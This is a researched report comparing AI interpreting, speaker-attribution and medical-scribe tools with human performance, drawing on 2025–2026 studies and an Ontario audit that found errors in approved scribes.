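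Some omissions came from delay. Wordly sometimes started more than 32 seconds after the speaker, so the last sentences of a speech sometimes never reached the listeners. WHO's interpreters put the usual human delay at no more than 5 seconds. The system also had trouble identifying the language being spoken. In a series that switched between all six languages, the average score was 40%, compared with 48% when the testers set the language in advance.

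The test was deliberately hard. The team picked speeches for their regional accents, figures, acronyms, cultural references and speed, and classed half of them as very fast. No human interpreters took the same test, so nobody knows how many would have reached 75%. The graders were the organization's interpreters and translators, along with a current and a former teacher of interpreting from the University of Geneva. They had the right expertise, but AI interpreting could affect their profession. When no grader knew both languages, the graders compared the output with an English translation of the speech, which could have introduced errors.

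WHO concluded that AI interpreting was still experimental and not fit for meetings with outside participants. It could be used in internal staff meetings, preferably with people present who understood the languages and could catch serious misunderstandings. The team also asked for recordings so it could check the quality afterwards.

### A scripted conversation in the clinic

A trial in Houston produced much better results, but under much easier conditions. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an app built as a cascade. Pairs of native speakers acted out three scripted conversations between an ear, nose and throat doctor and a patient, 33 lines in all. The app and two certified medical interpreters translated the lines between English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the recordings from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities, without being told which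 were the app's.

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the app was at most slightly worse than the interpreters, within a margin set in advance. Singh and colleagues set that margin at 0.30 points. They subtracted the app's average rating from the interpreters' and calculated a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap. The app passed only if the top of that range was below 0.30.

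| Quality | Interpreters' lead | Top of the range | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
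| Rhythm and intonation | 0.59 | 0.81 | No |
| Confidence in clinical use | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

The app was therefore nearly as good as the interpreters on content but much worse on delivery. The usual worry is roughly the opposite, that output will be fluent but wrong. A robotic voice may make listeners more careful, though the trial didn't test that.

Average ratings are a weak guide to rare, serious errors. Suppose a system gets a perfect 5 on 32 of the 33 lines, but reverses the meaning of the other and gets a 1. Its average is 4.88, higher than the 4.82 that the human interpreters scored for meaning. The app scored 4.70, which could reflect many trivial flaws or a few dangerous ones. Singh and colleagues reviewed the raters' comments and the recordings, and found that most of the remaining problems were in delivery.

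Agreement between the raters was low, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Only four of them rated the third conversation. When Singh and colleagues tightened the margin to 0.20 and used just the first two conversations, the app passed only on terminology. The raters may also have recognised the app's synthetic voice and marked it down. Other factors may have favoured the app. The scripts had none of the interruptions and background noise of a real clinic, and the researchers work at UTHealth Houston, which developed the app.

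The app took 9.7 seconds on average to deliver each message. Singh and colleagues consider this short enough for people taking turns, but ten messages would add more than a minute and a half of waiting. They recommend the app as a supplement when interpreters are hard to get, and a certified interpreter for high-stakes conversations.

### How often do medical interpreters make mistakes?

Real doctors' speech was harder for a machine than the Houston scripts. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) took 14 passages from recordings of outpatient visits, including every "um", "ah" and unfinished sentence. In early 2026 they had Google Translate's voice mode and human interpreters translate each passage into six languages. Professional translators who had not seen the originals translated the results back into English. A clinician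 then reviewed the passages that differed from the original, without knowing who or what had translated them.

The clinician found medically significant errors in 28 of the app's 84 translations (33.3%) and 4 of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%). The passages averaged 78.5 words, or about half a minute of speech. In ten minutes of similar speech from a doctor, a patient could expect about one passage with a medically significant error from the interpreters and about six from the app.

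One doctor's instruction, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache", came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning." A patient who heard that could easily take a daily medicine only on some days. Another doctor's explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, turned into something about "self-prevention".

The 4.8% applies to this group of interpreters, not to the whole profession. They had completed a four-week course and worked locally, but none had national certification. The Amharic interpreter made three of the group's four significant errors, and the Arabic, Burmese, Spanish and Swahili interpreters made none. The group also made many smaller mistakes, and researchers marked 20% of its passages as linguistically wrong, compared with 33% of the app's.

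The comparison was not quite even. The interpreters heard the original recordings, while the app heard an investigator reading the passages aloud, which probably gave it clearer sound. The translation back into English may also have introduced some errors or corrected others.

Many patients don't have a trained interpreter and rely on a relative or a bilingual member of staff. Feinberg and colleagues report that earlier studies found more errors with clinical consequences when untrained people interpreted than when professionals did. For a clinic that cannot get a trained interpreter, the useful comparison is between an app and an untrained person, such as the patient's daughter. None of the trials described here made that comparison, so the app's poor results against trained interpreters don't show that it is worse than the help patients would otherwise get.

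Human errors can be just as silent as machine errors. The patient who hears the wrong instruction about headaches cannot check it, whether a person or a machine translated it, and the doctor may record that the patient understood. Interpreters can ask the speaker to repeat something or, as in an example from *Toward Machine Interpreting*, tell the listener that the speaker "may have said 'revenue'", but only when they realise they are unsure.

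Good interpreters make some changes that listeners aren't meant to notice. Textbook advice allows them to silently correct a slip that is obvious from context, such as "million" for "billion". They may replace a list of household machines with "electrical appliances" to keep up with the speaker. WHO's interpreters note that a colleague who doesn't recognise a president's name can say "the president". These choices usually help, but when the interpreter guesses wrong or drops something important, the listener again has no sign of it.

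### Why do the studies disagree?

Two small studies from 2026 appear to contradict each other. For *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026) staged a live event in Warsaw in June 2025, with a Polish introduction, an English lecture on Japanese culture and questions from the audience. In samples totalling 2,073 words, two EU-accredited interpreters made 11 errors between them, two students made 27, and two commercial systems made 53 and 51. In a passage about a couple who take a Japanese woman's child away, one system translated what they do as "receive the Japanese". The other system read a punctuation mark aloud as "Dot".

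Ioannidis (2026), in *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output*, instead found fewer errors in the machine's output, with 28 in the AI version and 49 in the official Greek interpretation of three European Parliament speeches (2,152 words in total). But the AI was DeepL, a text translation service, working from a finished transcript. It didn't have to keep up with a speaker or start translating a sentence before the speaker had finished it, so the study tested translation under the best conditions, not live interpreting.

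The comparison also depends on how researchers count errors. Of the 49 errors in the Greek interpretation, 31 were omissions, and Ioannidis classed most of the 49 as minor. Leaving out omissions reverses the result, with 18 errors for the interpreters and 28 for DeepL. The interpreters made 4 major errors and DeepL made 3. The accredited interpreters in Warsaw made about 5 errors per 1,000 words, while the European Parliament's made about 23. The speeches were different, but interpreters from the same institutions are unlikely to differ that much in skill. Korybski and colleagues did not weight their counts by severity, and Ioannidis was the only person to mark the Greek.

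Automatic scoring can bias a comparison in the same way. Pan and Seeber (2026), whose work Ding summarises, compared four systems with professional interpreters in five target languages. The systems covered more of the source than the interpreters did. But Pan and Seeber warn that their measure can count skilful condensation as omission, and no experts rated the machine output.

These scoring problems help explain why claims of human-level accuracy coexist with poor results in live use, which Fantinuoli calls the "accuracy illusion". In 2024 one research team reported that its English–Chinese system had reached human parity on largely unprepared speech. But Ding points out that the team took its human standard from earlier publications instead of having interpreters work on the same speeches.

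The type of speech explains part of the disagreement. Systems did badly on unscripted speech (Ding's interview, the Warsaw lecture and Feinberg and colleagues' doctors), while the best ones did well on Sunak's speech and the Houston scripts. Wordly is an exception because it failed on formal speeches. Another is an experiment Fantinuoli and Prandi published in 2021, in which the machine conveyed slightly more information than the interpreters even though four of the five speeches were impromptu. The experiment used only five two-minute extracts, each with a different interpreter.

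Error rates vary widely by language, even within one product. Google Translate's rate of medically significant errors was 14% for Spanish and Vietnamese, and 43% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. Burmese had the highest rate, at 57%. The Houston trial's results are therefore weak evidence of how well the app would work for a patient who speaks Burmese, even if the app offers the language.

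The Warsaw test took place in June 2025, and the tests by Ding and by Feinberg and colleagues took place in early 2026. Companies update these products often, so some of the errors found may be gone by now. But no two of these studies ran the same recordings through an older and a newer version, so they can't show how fast the error rate is falling.

Finally, the people who ran or graded these tests often had a stake in the results. Interpreters and their teachers graded Wordly, and staff at the university that developed LingualAI designed and analysed its trial. Ding teaches interpreting and was one of two raters, but took more precautions than most. The raters marked machine and human transcripts mixed together and without names, although experienced interpreters could probably still recognise the weaker systems, especially in the interview. If the raters were harsher on output they took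 for a machine's, the gap Ding found between the speech and the interview may be somewhat too wide.

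## How often are words assigned to the wrong person?

A transcript can have almost every word right and still attribute many of them to the wrong person. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four AI systems on 27 published body-camera recordings from UK police forces, 118 minutes in all. The best system, their own, got 5.7% of the words wrong but failed to identify the speaker of 27.7% of utterances, even though it only had to classify each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were 7.9% and 30.8%.

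Utterances that a system missed entirely also count as speaker errors here. These missed utterances probably explain only part of the 27.7%, because so few words were wrong or missing, unless most of the utterances were very short. The recordings were probably harder than routine police footage, because most came from news outlets and the sample over-represents serious, high-profile incidents.

### How a system works out who is speaking

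*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps of diarization. The system first finds the parts of the recording that contain speech and cuts them into short pieces. A neural network then turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents the speaker's voice, so pieces from the same person should get similar numbers. Finally, the system groups pieces with similar numbers and labels each group, for example as "speaker 0". Some newer systems do all this in a single network.

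Often one program transcribes the words and another identifies who is speaking, so the product has to match words to speakers by time. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) assigns each word in body-camera audio to the speaker whose segment overlaps it most. If the two programs disagree about timing by a fraction of a second, words at the edge of a turn can go to the wrong person. *DiarizationLM* (2024) gives the example of the reply "how are you", where a small mismatch assigns "how" and "you" to the other speaker.

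Labels such as "speaker 0" still have to be matched to names. OpenAI's *Build a Speaker-Aware Meeting Intelligence Pipeline with Audio Diarization* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that a customer can send a two-to-ten-second clip of a known person's voice with the recording. Without a clip, the labels stay generic, and "speaker 0" in one meeting may be someone else in the next. Some products guess the names. In an example from *OSynth* (2026), a system with no list of names gave a participant called Devon Ashby a different, similar-sounding first name in each of two meetings. Adding a list of names and a voice sample fixed both errors.

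If each participant has a separate audio channel, as when everyone joins a video call from their own device, the system can assign all the words on a channel to the person using it. This fails if two people share a laptop or if one person's microphone picks up another's voice. A single microphone on a table mixes all the voices into one signal, so the system has to work out from the sound alone how many people there are and when each one speaks.

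### Merged, split and swapped speakers

Diarization can merge two people under one label, split one person between two labels, or swap two people's labels. Similar voices are a common cause of merging. *DeEscalWild* (2026), which used police recordings, reports that systems often gave two officers the same label when both were giving commands. It also found that some labels changed partway through a conversation, for example from a role to a name after someone introduced themselves, which made one person appear to be two.

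A system can swap two speakers' labels when it processes a long meeting in pieces. *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization* (2026) tested models that work on 30 seconds at a time, so a further step has to match the speakers in each piece to those in the next. If that step confuses two people, each person's words are assigned to the other until the labels change back.

The number of speakers sometimes reveals the error. *Toward accurate speaker inventories for online speaker diarization* (2026) explains that a merge leaves too few speakers and a split leaves too many. But a meeting with one merge and one split has the right number, and a swap doesn't change the number.

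Overlapping speech makes all of these errors more likely, because a voice fingerprint taken while two people are talking describes neither of them. Many products can't show when speech overlaps. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested five commercial transcription services on meetings in which about 30% of the speech overlapped. Four of them almost never marked two people as speaking at once, because they assign each word or segment to a single speaker.

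Short replies such as "yes" or "no" can matter more than the sentence they interrupt, but they are hard to assign to the right speaker because they contain little sound to compare and often come while someone else is still talking. Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Spoke What When?* that VibeVoice, a recogniser built on a language model, often transcribed only the dominant speaker during overlap and dropped the short responses.

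### How a 2% error rate can hide an agreement

The standard measure is the diarization error rate. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) traces its definition to a 2003 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency:

(missed speech + false speech + speaker confusion) ÷ total speech time

Missed speech is time when someone was talking but the system assigned no speaker. False speech is time when the system assigned a speaker but nobody was talking. Speaker confusion is time when the system assigned speech to the wrong person.

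Suppose a supplier quotes a price in a meeting with a manager, whose approval is required, and an engineer, who has no authority to approve it. The meeting lasts ten minutes, and someone is talking throughout. The system attributes 12 seconds of the engineer's speech to the manager and makes no other mistakes. The error rate is 12 ÷ 600, or 2%, which is much better than current systems usually achieve in office meetings. But during those 12 seconds the engineer said "I agree to that price", so the transcript wrongly shows that the manager approved it.

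Other measures count words instead of time. At 150 words a minute, the meeting has 1,500 words, and about 30 of them are in the 12 seconds. Deonise, Coconu and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker-attributed meeting transcription refinement with constrained open-weight language models*, define two such measures:

- The word diarization error rate is the share of transcribed words that have the wrong speaker. Here it is 30 ÷ 1,500, or 2%.
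- The per-speaker word error rate compares everything the transcript gives each person with everything that person said. The 30 words are missing from the engineer's part and extra in the manager's, so they count twice, and the rate is 60 ÷ 1,500, or 4%.

The ordinary word error rate ignores speakers, so it is zero.

A reader is unlikely to notice the mistake either, because "I agree to that price" is correctly transcribed, grammatical and a normal thing for a manager to say. Automatic checks can miss it too. OpenAI's guide recommends that every decision in a meeting summary cite a quote from the transcript, so that software can confirm the quote is there. The manager's approval would pass this check because the quote appears in the transcript under the manager's name. The guide also suggests that people check speakers against the recording, which could reveal the error.

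A high diarization error rate, on the other hand, can be fairly harmless. Lanzendörfer and colleagues found that missed speech was the largest source of error, and that the missed pieces averaged about 0.35 seconds and mostly came from the beginnings and ends of longer turns. Many tests ignore errors within a small margin of these points, which lowers the error rate considerably. On the same collection of office meetings, the open-source diarizer DiariZen had an error rate of 7.7% in Tawara and colleagues' test, which allowed a quarter-second margin, and 18.3% in Vispute and colleagues' test, which allowed none. The two tests also used different microphones and possibly different versions of DiariZen.

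### Results on realistic recordings

Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested five diarizers on 196.6 hours of phone calls, meetings and broadcasts in five languages. PyannoteAI, a commercial service, had the lowest average error rate, 11.2%, followed by DiariZen with 13.3%. On phone calls, PyannoteAI's rate was 8.3% in German, 13.8% in Japanese and 14.3% in Spanish.

Errors did not always increase with the number of speakers. PyannoteAI's error rate was 9.9% with two speakers and 6.6% with five or more. This is probably because the recordings with many speakers were mostly broadcasts and press events, where people rarely talk over each other, while most of the two-person recordings were phone calls, which had much more overlap.

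Error rates vary in the same way across meetings. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) scored diarization on seven American local government meetings. Error rates were at most 6.8% in orderly council sessions, but between 17% and 22% in school-committee and subcommittee sessions, which had more noise and overlapping speech. The people who prepared the correct answers started from the diarizer's own draft, so the true error rates may be higher.

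Tawara and colleagues tested whole transcription systems on interviews, office meetings and dinner parties. The per-speaker word error rates in the table include both misheard words and words assigned to the wrong speaker.

| System | Interviews (2 people) | Office meetings (3–7 people) | Dinner parties (4 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCoW, one microphone | 14.5% | 23.2% | 34.0% |
| VibeVoice, one microphone | 16.0% | 35.8% | 68.8% |
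| Voxtral Mini Transcribe v2, one microphone | 19.4% | 54.4% | Failed |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, one microphone | 58.3% | 39.1% | 91.2% |
| NTT's system, several microphones | 15.0% | 14.5% | 23.6% |

DiCoW and NTT's system have a separate diarization step, while the other three use a language model to transcribe speech and label speakers in a single step. Voxtral failed because it labeled more than 50 speakers at some of the four-person dinners. Some of the researchers had helped build DiCoW or NTT's system, so they may have known how to get better results from those two.

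Using several microphones helped most where people talked over each other. In the office meetings, utterances that overlapped with someone else's contained about three quarters of the words and about 90% of the errors. DiCoW got 29% of the words wrong in overlapping utterances and 7.8% in the rest.

These rates don't show how many words were assigned to the wrong speaker, but Vispute and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. They ran the commercial services on 129 office meetings, each recorded with one microphone. ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI and Deepgram had ordinary word error rates between 30% and 32%, and per-speaker rates of 33.6%, 37.2% and 55.1%. A word assigned to the wrong speaker counts twice in the per-speaker rate, so half the difference between the two rates suggests that the services misassigned about 2%, 3% and 12% of words. The true shares may be higher, because the ordinary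 rate also counts errors when a system writes overlapping remarks in a different order.

A buyer who compared only ordinary word error rates would therefore have seen almost no difference between the three services. Vispute and colleagues work or worked for Foyer, which makes a competing product, so an independent repeat would be useful.

Recognising the same person from one meeting to the next was harder still. Vispute and colleagues added a voice-matching service to do this across 129 meetings with a total of 12 participants. The system counted 71 different people when the service was combined with OpenAI's transcripts, and 75 with PyannoteAI's. Someone who searched such an archive for everything a colleague had promised would find only some of it.

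### Can a language model tell who spoke from the words?

The wording of a conversation often shows where the speaker changes. In "how are you I am good", the second person almost certainly starts at "I". Developers therefore use language models to correct speaker labels after diarization.

*SEAL* (Kumar, Paturi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much wrong speaker labels added to the word error rate in three collections of phone calls. A language model that saw only the transcript reduced the added error from 3.7 to 2.7 percentage points on calls similar to those in its training. On the other two collections, it increased the added error from 5.4 to 5.7 points and from 3.9 to 4.7.

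Kumar and colleagues then gave the model the diarizer's audio-based confidence in each word's speaker, rated "low", "medium" or "high", and allowed it to change only the speaker labels. They report that this reduced speaker errors by 24% to 43% across the three collections. The model did better with the confidence ratings than without them.

A model with more freedom can also damage the words. Deonise and colleagues asked small Qwen models to correct speaker labels in transcripts of business meetings. The per-speaker word error rate rose from about 52% to between 58% and 83%, depending on the model and the instructions, and the worst version cut the transcripts to about a third of their length. When the researchers rejected any output that changed the text too much, the rate was about 51%, only slightly better than before correction.

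Even larger models can't reliably identify speakers from wording alone. *SPARC* (2026) gave language models about 200 words of someone's speech and asked whether the same person had produced another set of samples on a different topic. The two best models were wrong about 25% to 29% of the time when the decision threshold was set so that false matches and missed matches were equally common. In *Voices as Handles* (2026), GPT-5.6 read 120 conversations without speaker labels and estimated how many people took part. Its estimate was exactly right for about 34% of the conversations and within one person for 72%.

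These corrections have the same weakness as speech recognition that relies on context, which can turn an unusual dose into a common one. A language model tends to assign a sentence to the person most likely to say it. Managers approve prices more often than engineers do, so if the engineer in the supplier's meeting said "I agree to that price", a model reading the transcript might leave the sentence under the manager's name, or even move it there from the engineer's, which would make the transcript more believable but less accurate.

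### When an interpreter says "I"

Better diarization can't determine whose words an interpreter is conveying, because interpreters normally speak in the first person for both sides. When a patient says in Spanish that she has stopped taking her tablets, the interpreter says "I've stopped taking my tablets", and a perfect diarizer labels this as the interpreter's speech. Moments later the interpreter may say in Spanish "I want you to start again tomorrow", where "I" means the doctor.

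A bilingual reader can work this out from a transcript that keeps both languages. But if the product keeps only the English, the patient's own words are lost and the interpreter seems to have stopped taking the tablets. If the product has only two roles, doctor and patient, it has to label the interpreter as one of them. Interpreters often call themselves "the interpreter" when they speak for themselves, which helps a listener but may cause errors in software designed for speakers who say "I".

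Machine interpreting can cause the same confusion during a live conversation. Suppose a patient and her husband both speak Spanish, and an app translates them into English with one synthetic voice. When the doctor hears "I take insulin", she can't tell from the voice which of them said it. She may have seen who was speaking, but the translation can come several seconds later, and on a phone call she can't see either of them.

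The app could distinguish the doctor from the couple by language. To distinguish the husband from the wife, it would have to diarize the Spanish before translating it, then give each spouse a different voice or announce who is speaking. If it made a diarization error, the doctor would hear a correct translation attributed to the wrong spouse. The benchmarks above tested systems on people talking directly to each other, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen.

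### What is known about the harm

Researchers have measured diarization errors much more than their consequences. Mustafa and Husain argue that the worst errors in police records would include attributing someone else's threats to a suspect or someone else's statement to a witness. They tested a system that police have not used, and they didn't measure how often these errors happen or whether reviewers would catch them.

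The risk may not fall equally on everyone in a police recording. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) points out that a body camera often records the officer more clearly than the civilian, because the officer wears the microphone. It also found that overlapping speech made transcripts less accurate in tense, complicated encounters, the ones police managers most want to review.

Some evidence suggests that wrong attributions end up in the answers people rely on about meetings. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft searched for questions that AI assistants would answer badly from a meeting transcript. Misattributed speech, overconfident paraphrase and unjustified claims about quantity together made up more than 60% of the failures. The assistants worked from written transcripts, so they could name the wrong person even when the transcript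 was correct.

The search was designed to find failures, so it can't show how often an ordinary question gets a wrong name in reply. It also didn't track what people did with the answers. Vispute and colleagues likewise leave it to future research to determine whether wrong speaker labels change the decisions a summary reports or the person it names as responsible for a task.

The harm also depends on how people use the transcript. In the study of local government meetings, the city with the worst diarization still had one of the highest scores, 90.8%, for sorting speakers into roles. The system classified several clips from each speaker and took the majority result, so a few misplaced clips made no difference. Someone who quotes one sentence, or checks who accepted a price, depends on that one line being assigned to the right person.

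## What do AI-written notes and summaries get wrong?

An AI scribe can write a wrong note from a perfect transcript, because its language model has to select what to keep, rephrase it and put it under the right heading. *One note in three* gives the most detailed count of such errors. For that paper, Sebastian Fox and three colleagues ran the same 142 medical consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026, which produced 565 notes. A deliberately strict check confirmed at least one error in 177 of them (31.3%).

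No real patients took part. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors, 45 came from a research collection of American clinic visits, and Fox's team wrote the other 40. AI models did both the searching and the checking, in three steps:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven times it looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose, and once it looked for anything else. It listed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.
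2. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately compared each of these with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a suspected error whenever they could defend doing so.
3. When the two models disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

Only 618 suspected errors remained, about one in ten. Two searches could find the same error, and the team estimates that the 618 reports describe about 265 different errors. The 31.3% figure is a share of notes, so duplicate reports don't affect it.

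Two clinicians then checked samples of the results. A doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 suspected errors that the models had rated important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be real, so the strict check may have thrown out many real errors. But the clinicians may have been inclined to agree with any error they were shown, and the samples were too small and one-sided to rule that out.

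The test conditions made some errors more likely than they would be in a clinic. Scribes in hospitals often get the patient's name, sex and appointment date from the medical record, but the scribes tested had only the conversation. When a name was inaudible, they sometimes made one up. One note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Without invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a confirmed error falls to 24.8%.

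The share also varied by product, at 21%, 40% and 42%. These figures are not a fair ranking, because the product with the lowest rate worked from written transcripts, while the other two worked from recordings.

### Errors that look like ordinary notes

| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| On the phone, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient now but couldn't | A physical examination section describing the rash |
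| The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) with reception | The clinic performed the ECG today |
| The clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed it to a wrist brace | "Thumb spica applied" (a spica is a type of splint) |
| The patient's maternal grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
| The patient could take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
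| A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies | The patient is allergic to aspirin |

All six errors come from Fox's audit and could affect treatment, though all but the first look routine. A doctor who reads that the clinic has already done an ECG may look for the result instead of checking that the patient booked one. The invented allergy could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone who may be having a heart attack.

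The examples don't show how common each type of error is. The confirmed errors about relatives all came from one product's note of one consultation, and two products made the splint error in their notes of the same consultation. Invented examinations came from ten consultations, but the team didn't know how many of the 142 consultations took place remotely. The largest group of errors, involving allergies and medicines, occurred in 33 consultations and across all three products. All three also recorded plans or options as things that had already happened. For example, one note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

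Other errors depended on the product's design. One scribe often left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. One of its notes gave advice for gastroenteritis without mentioning the condition. This scribe made such errors in both of its note formats and the other two scribes made none, so the company could probably fix many of them by changing the format.

Summaries of written material can go wrong in similar ways, even without speech recognition. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* tested summaries of simulated patient records. One AI summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The summary was right that the dose had increased, but it gave a more common reason than the one in the record. The dose went up because the patient was tolerating the drug, and the blood test that would measure control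 hadn't been done yet.

A summary of a business meeting could report a suggestion as a decision, just as an AI scribe can record a planned test as a completed one. Khairy and colleagues searched for bad answers from meeting assistants and found that overconfident paraphrase was one of the main types of failure.

### The same notes, with 28% or 97% wrong

Fox's team also tested how much the error rate depended on the reviewer. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 suspected errors, under a more lenient instruction. Claude now had to confirm any error that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

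| Reviewer | Suspected errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share of suspected errors that Claude confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. For example, a strict reviewer can defend information under the wrong heading because it is in the note, but most doctors would want to move it. The strict panel confirmed 4.3% of suspected errors of this kind, and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%.

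Neither instruction gives the true error rate, because people disagree about what a note should contain. *One note in three* cites a study in which ten clinicians judged whether suspected errors in medical notes were real. Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

A published error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the reviewers counted as an error. A company can report a much lower rate by counting fewer things as errors, without improving its product. In another study that Fox's team cites, a company's researchers found that the share of notes with a problem fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as unsupported.

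Comparing products within one study is safer because the same reviewers judge them all, but the standard they use can still affect the result. Under the strict instruction, reviewers confirmed a share of suspected errors about 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and the two worst products swapped ranks.

### What other audits found

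Earlier audits relied on human reviewers. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro et al., 2025) used scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. Doctors in training read the doctor's part aloud to one of two commercial AI scribes, then checked the draft note for errors. They found 127 errors across 31 of the 44 notes (70%).

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial AI scribes and a free one on recordings of 14 simulated medical visits. They checked each note against a list of key details from the visit. On average, 26.3% of these details were missing or wrong. The four commercial products averaged between 17% and 23%, and the free one averaged 46%.

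The notes averaged three errors per visit that could cause moderate or severe harm. The only error the reviewers thought could be fatal came from the free product. The doctor had ordered immediate hospital admission and an intravenous-strength dose of antibiotics for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the note, the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

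Better speech recognition would have prevented only some of the errors. The transcripts that Anderson and colleagues could check had about 14 significant errors per visit, and only a fifth of these, or roughly three, affected the note. The notes averaged about 16 errors each. The language model probably introduced most of these when it wrote the notes, by leaving out or changing something that the transcript had right.

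Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied real appointments at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. They asked 31 physicians who had volunteered to try an AI scribe to rate some of their own draft notes, usually on the day of the visit. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% misused or misattributed something from the conversation. In 5.3%, the physician found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

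| Audit | Who looked for errors | Result | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One note in three* | AI models with a strict instruction | 31.3% of notes had an error | 23.1% of confirmed errors |
| Biro and colleagues | Doctors who had just read out the script | 70% of notes had an error | 83% of one product's errors, 54% of the other's |
| Anderson and colleagues | Researchers with a list of key details | 26.3% of details were missing or wrong | 76.3% of errors |
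| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians who had seen the patients | 5.3% of notes had a potentially serious error | In 18% of notes |

The 26.3% in Anderson and colleagues' study is a share of details, while Biro and colleagues' 70% is a share of notes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A note with one mistake among 50 key details would have a 2% error rate on the first measure, but the whole note would count as a failure on the second.

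The much lower share of omissions in Fox's audit is probably due to the strict instruction. A reviewer can check the transcript to settle whether a fact was invented, but can usually argue that a missing fact wasn't important. The AI panel confirmed 24.6% of suspected inventions and only 6.1% of suspected omissions. It also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a doctor might not look for it. Fox's audit found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that the physicians in California reported.

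The human-reviewed audits used products from 2024 and early 2025, while Fox's team used products from 2026. Because the methods differ so much, the results can't show whether scribes have improved.

### Ontario approved scribes that recorded the wrong drug

The Canadian province of Ontario found errors in every scribe it approved for its doctors to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent two simulated recordings to companies that wanted approval. Medical professionals then reviewed the notes. Of the 20 approved products:

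- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed
- 9 invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and 6 did so in both

These figures are shares of products rather than notes, so a product that got one drug wrong counts the same as one that makes the mistake every day. The test used only two recordings, so it can show that these errors were widespread across products but not how often a doctor would encounter them.

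The test may also have been too easy on the companies. They made the notes on their own premises and sent them in with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The Auditor General pointed out that a company could have processed a recording several times and chosen the best result.

Accuracy had little effect on which products Ontario approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for having a presence in Ontario. A company needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so it could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

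Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the errors happened while the government was testing the products, not during appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but the province later approved the products that made the errors. A stronger objection, from people at a meeting of the C.D. Howe Institute's health policy group, is that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025 and the technology is changing quickly (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026).

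### Do people write better notes?

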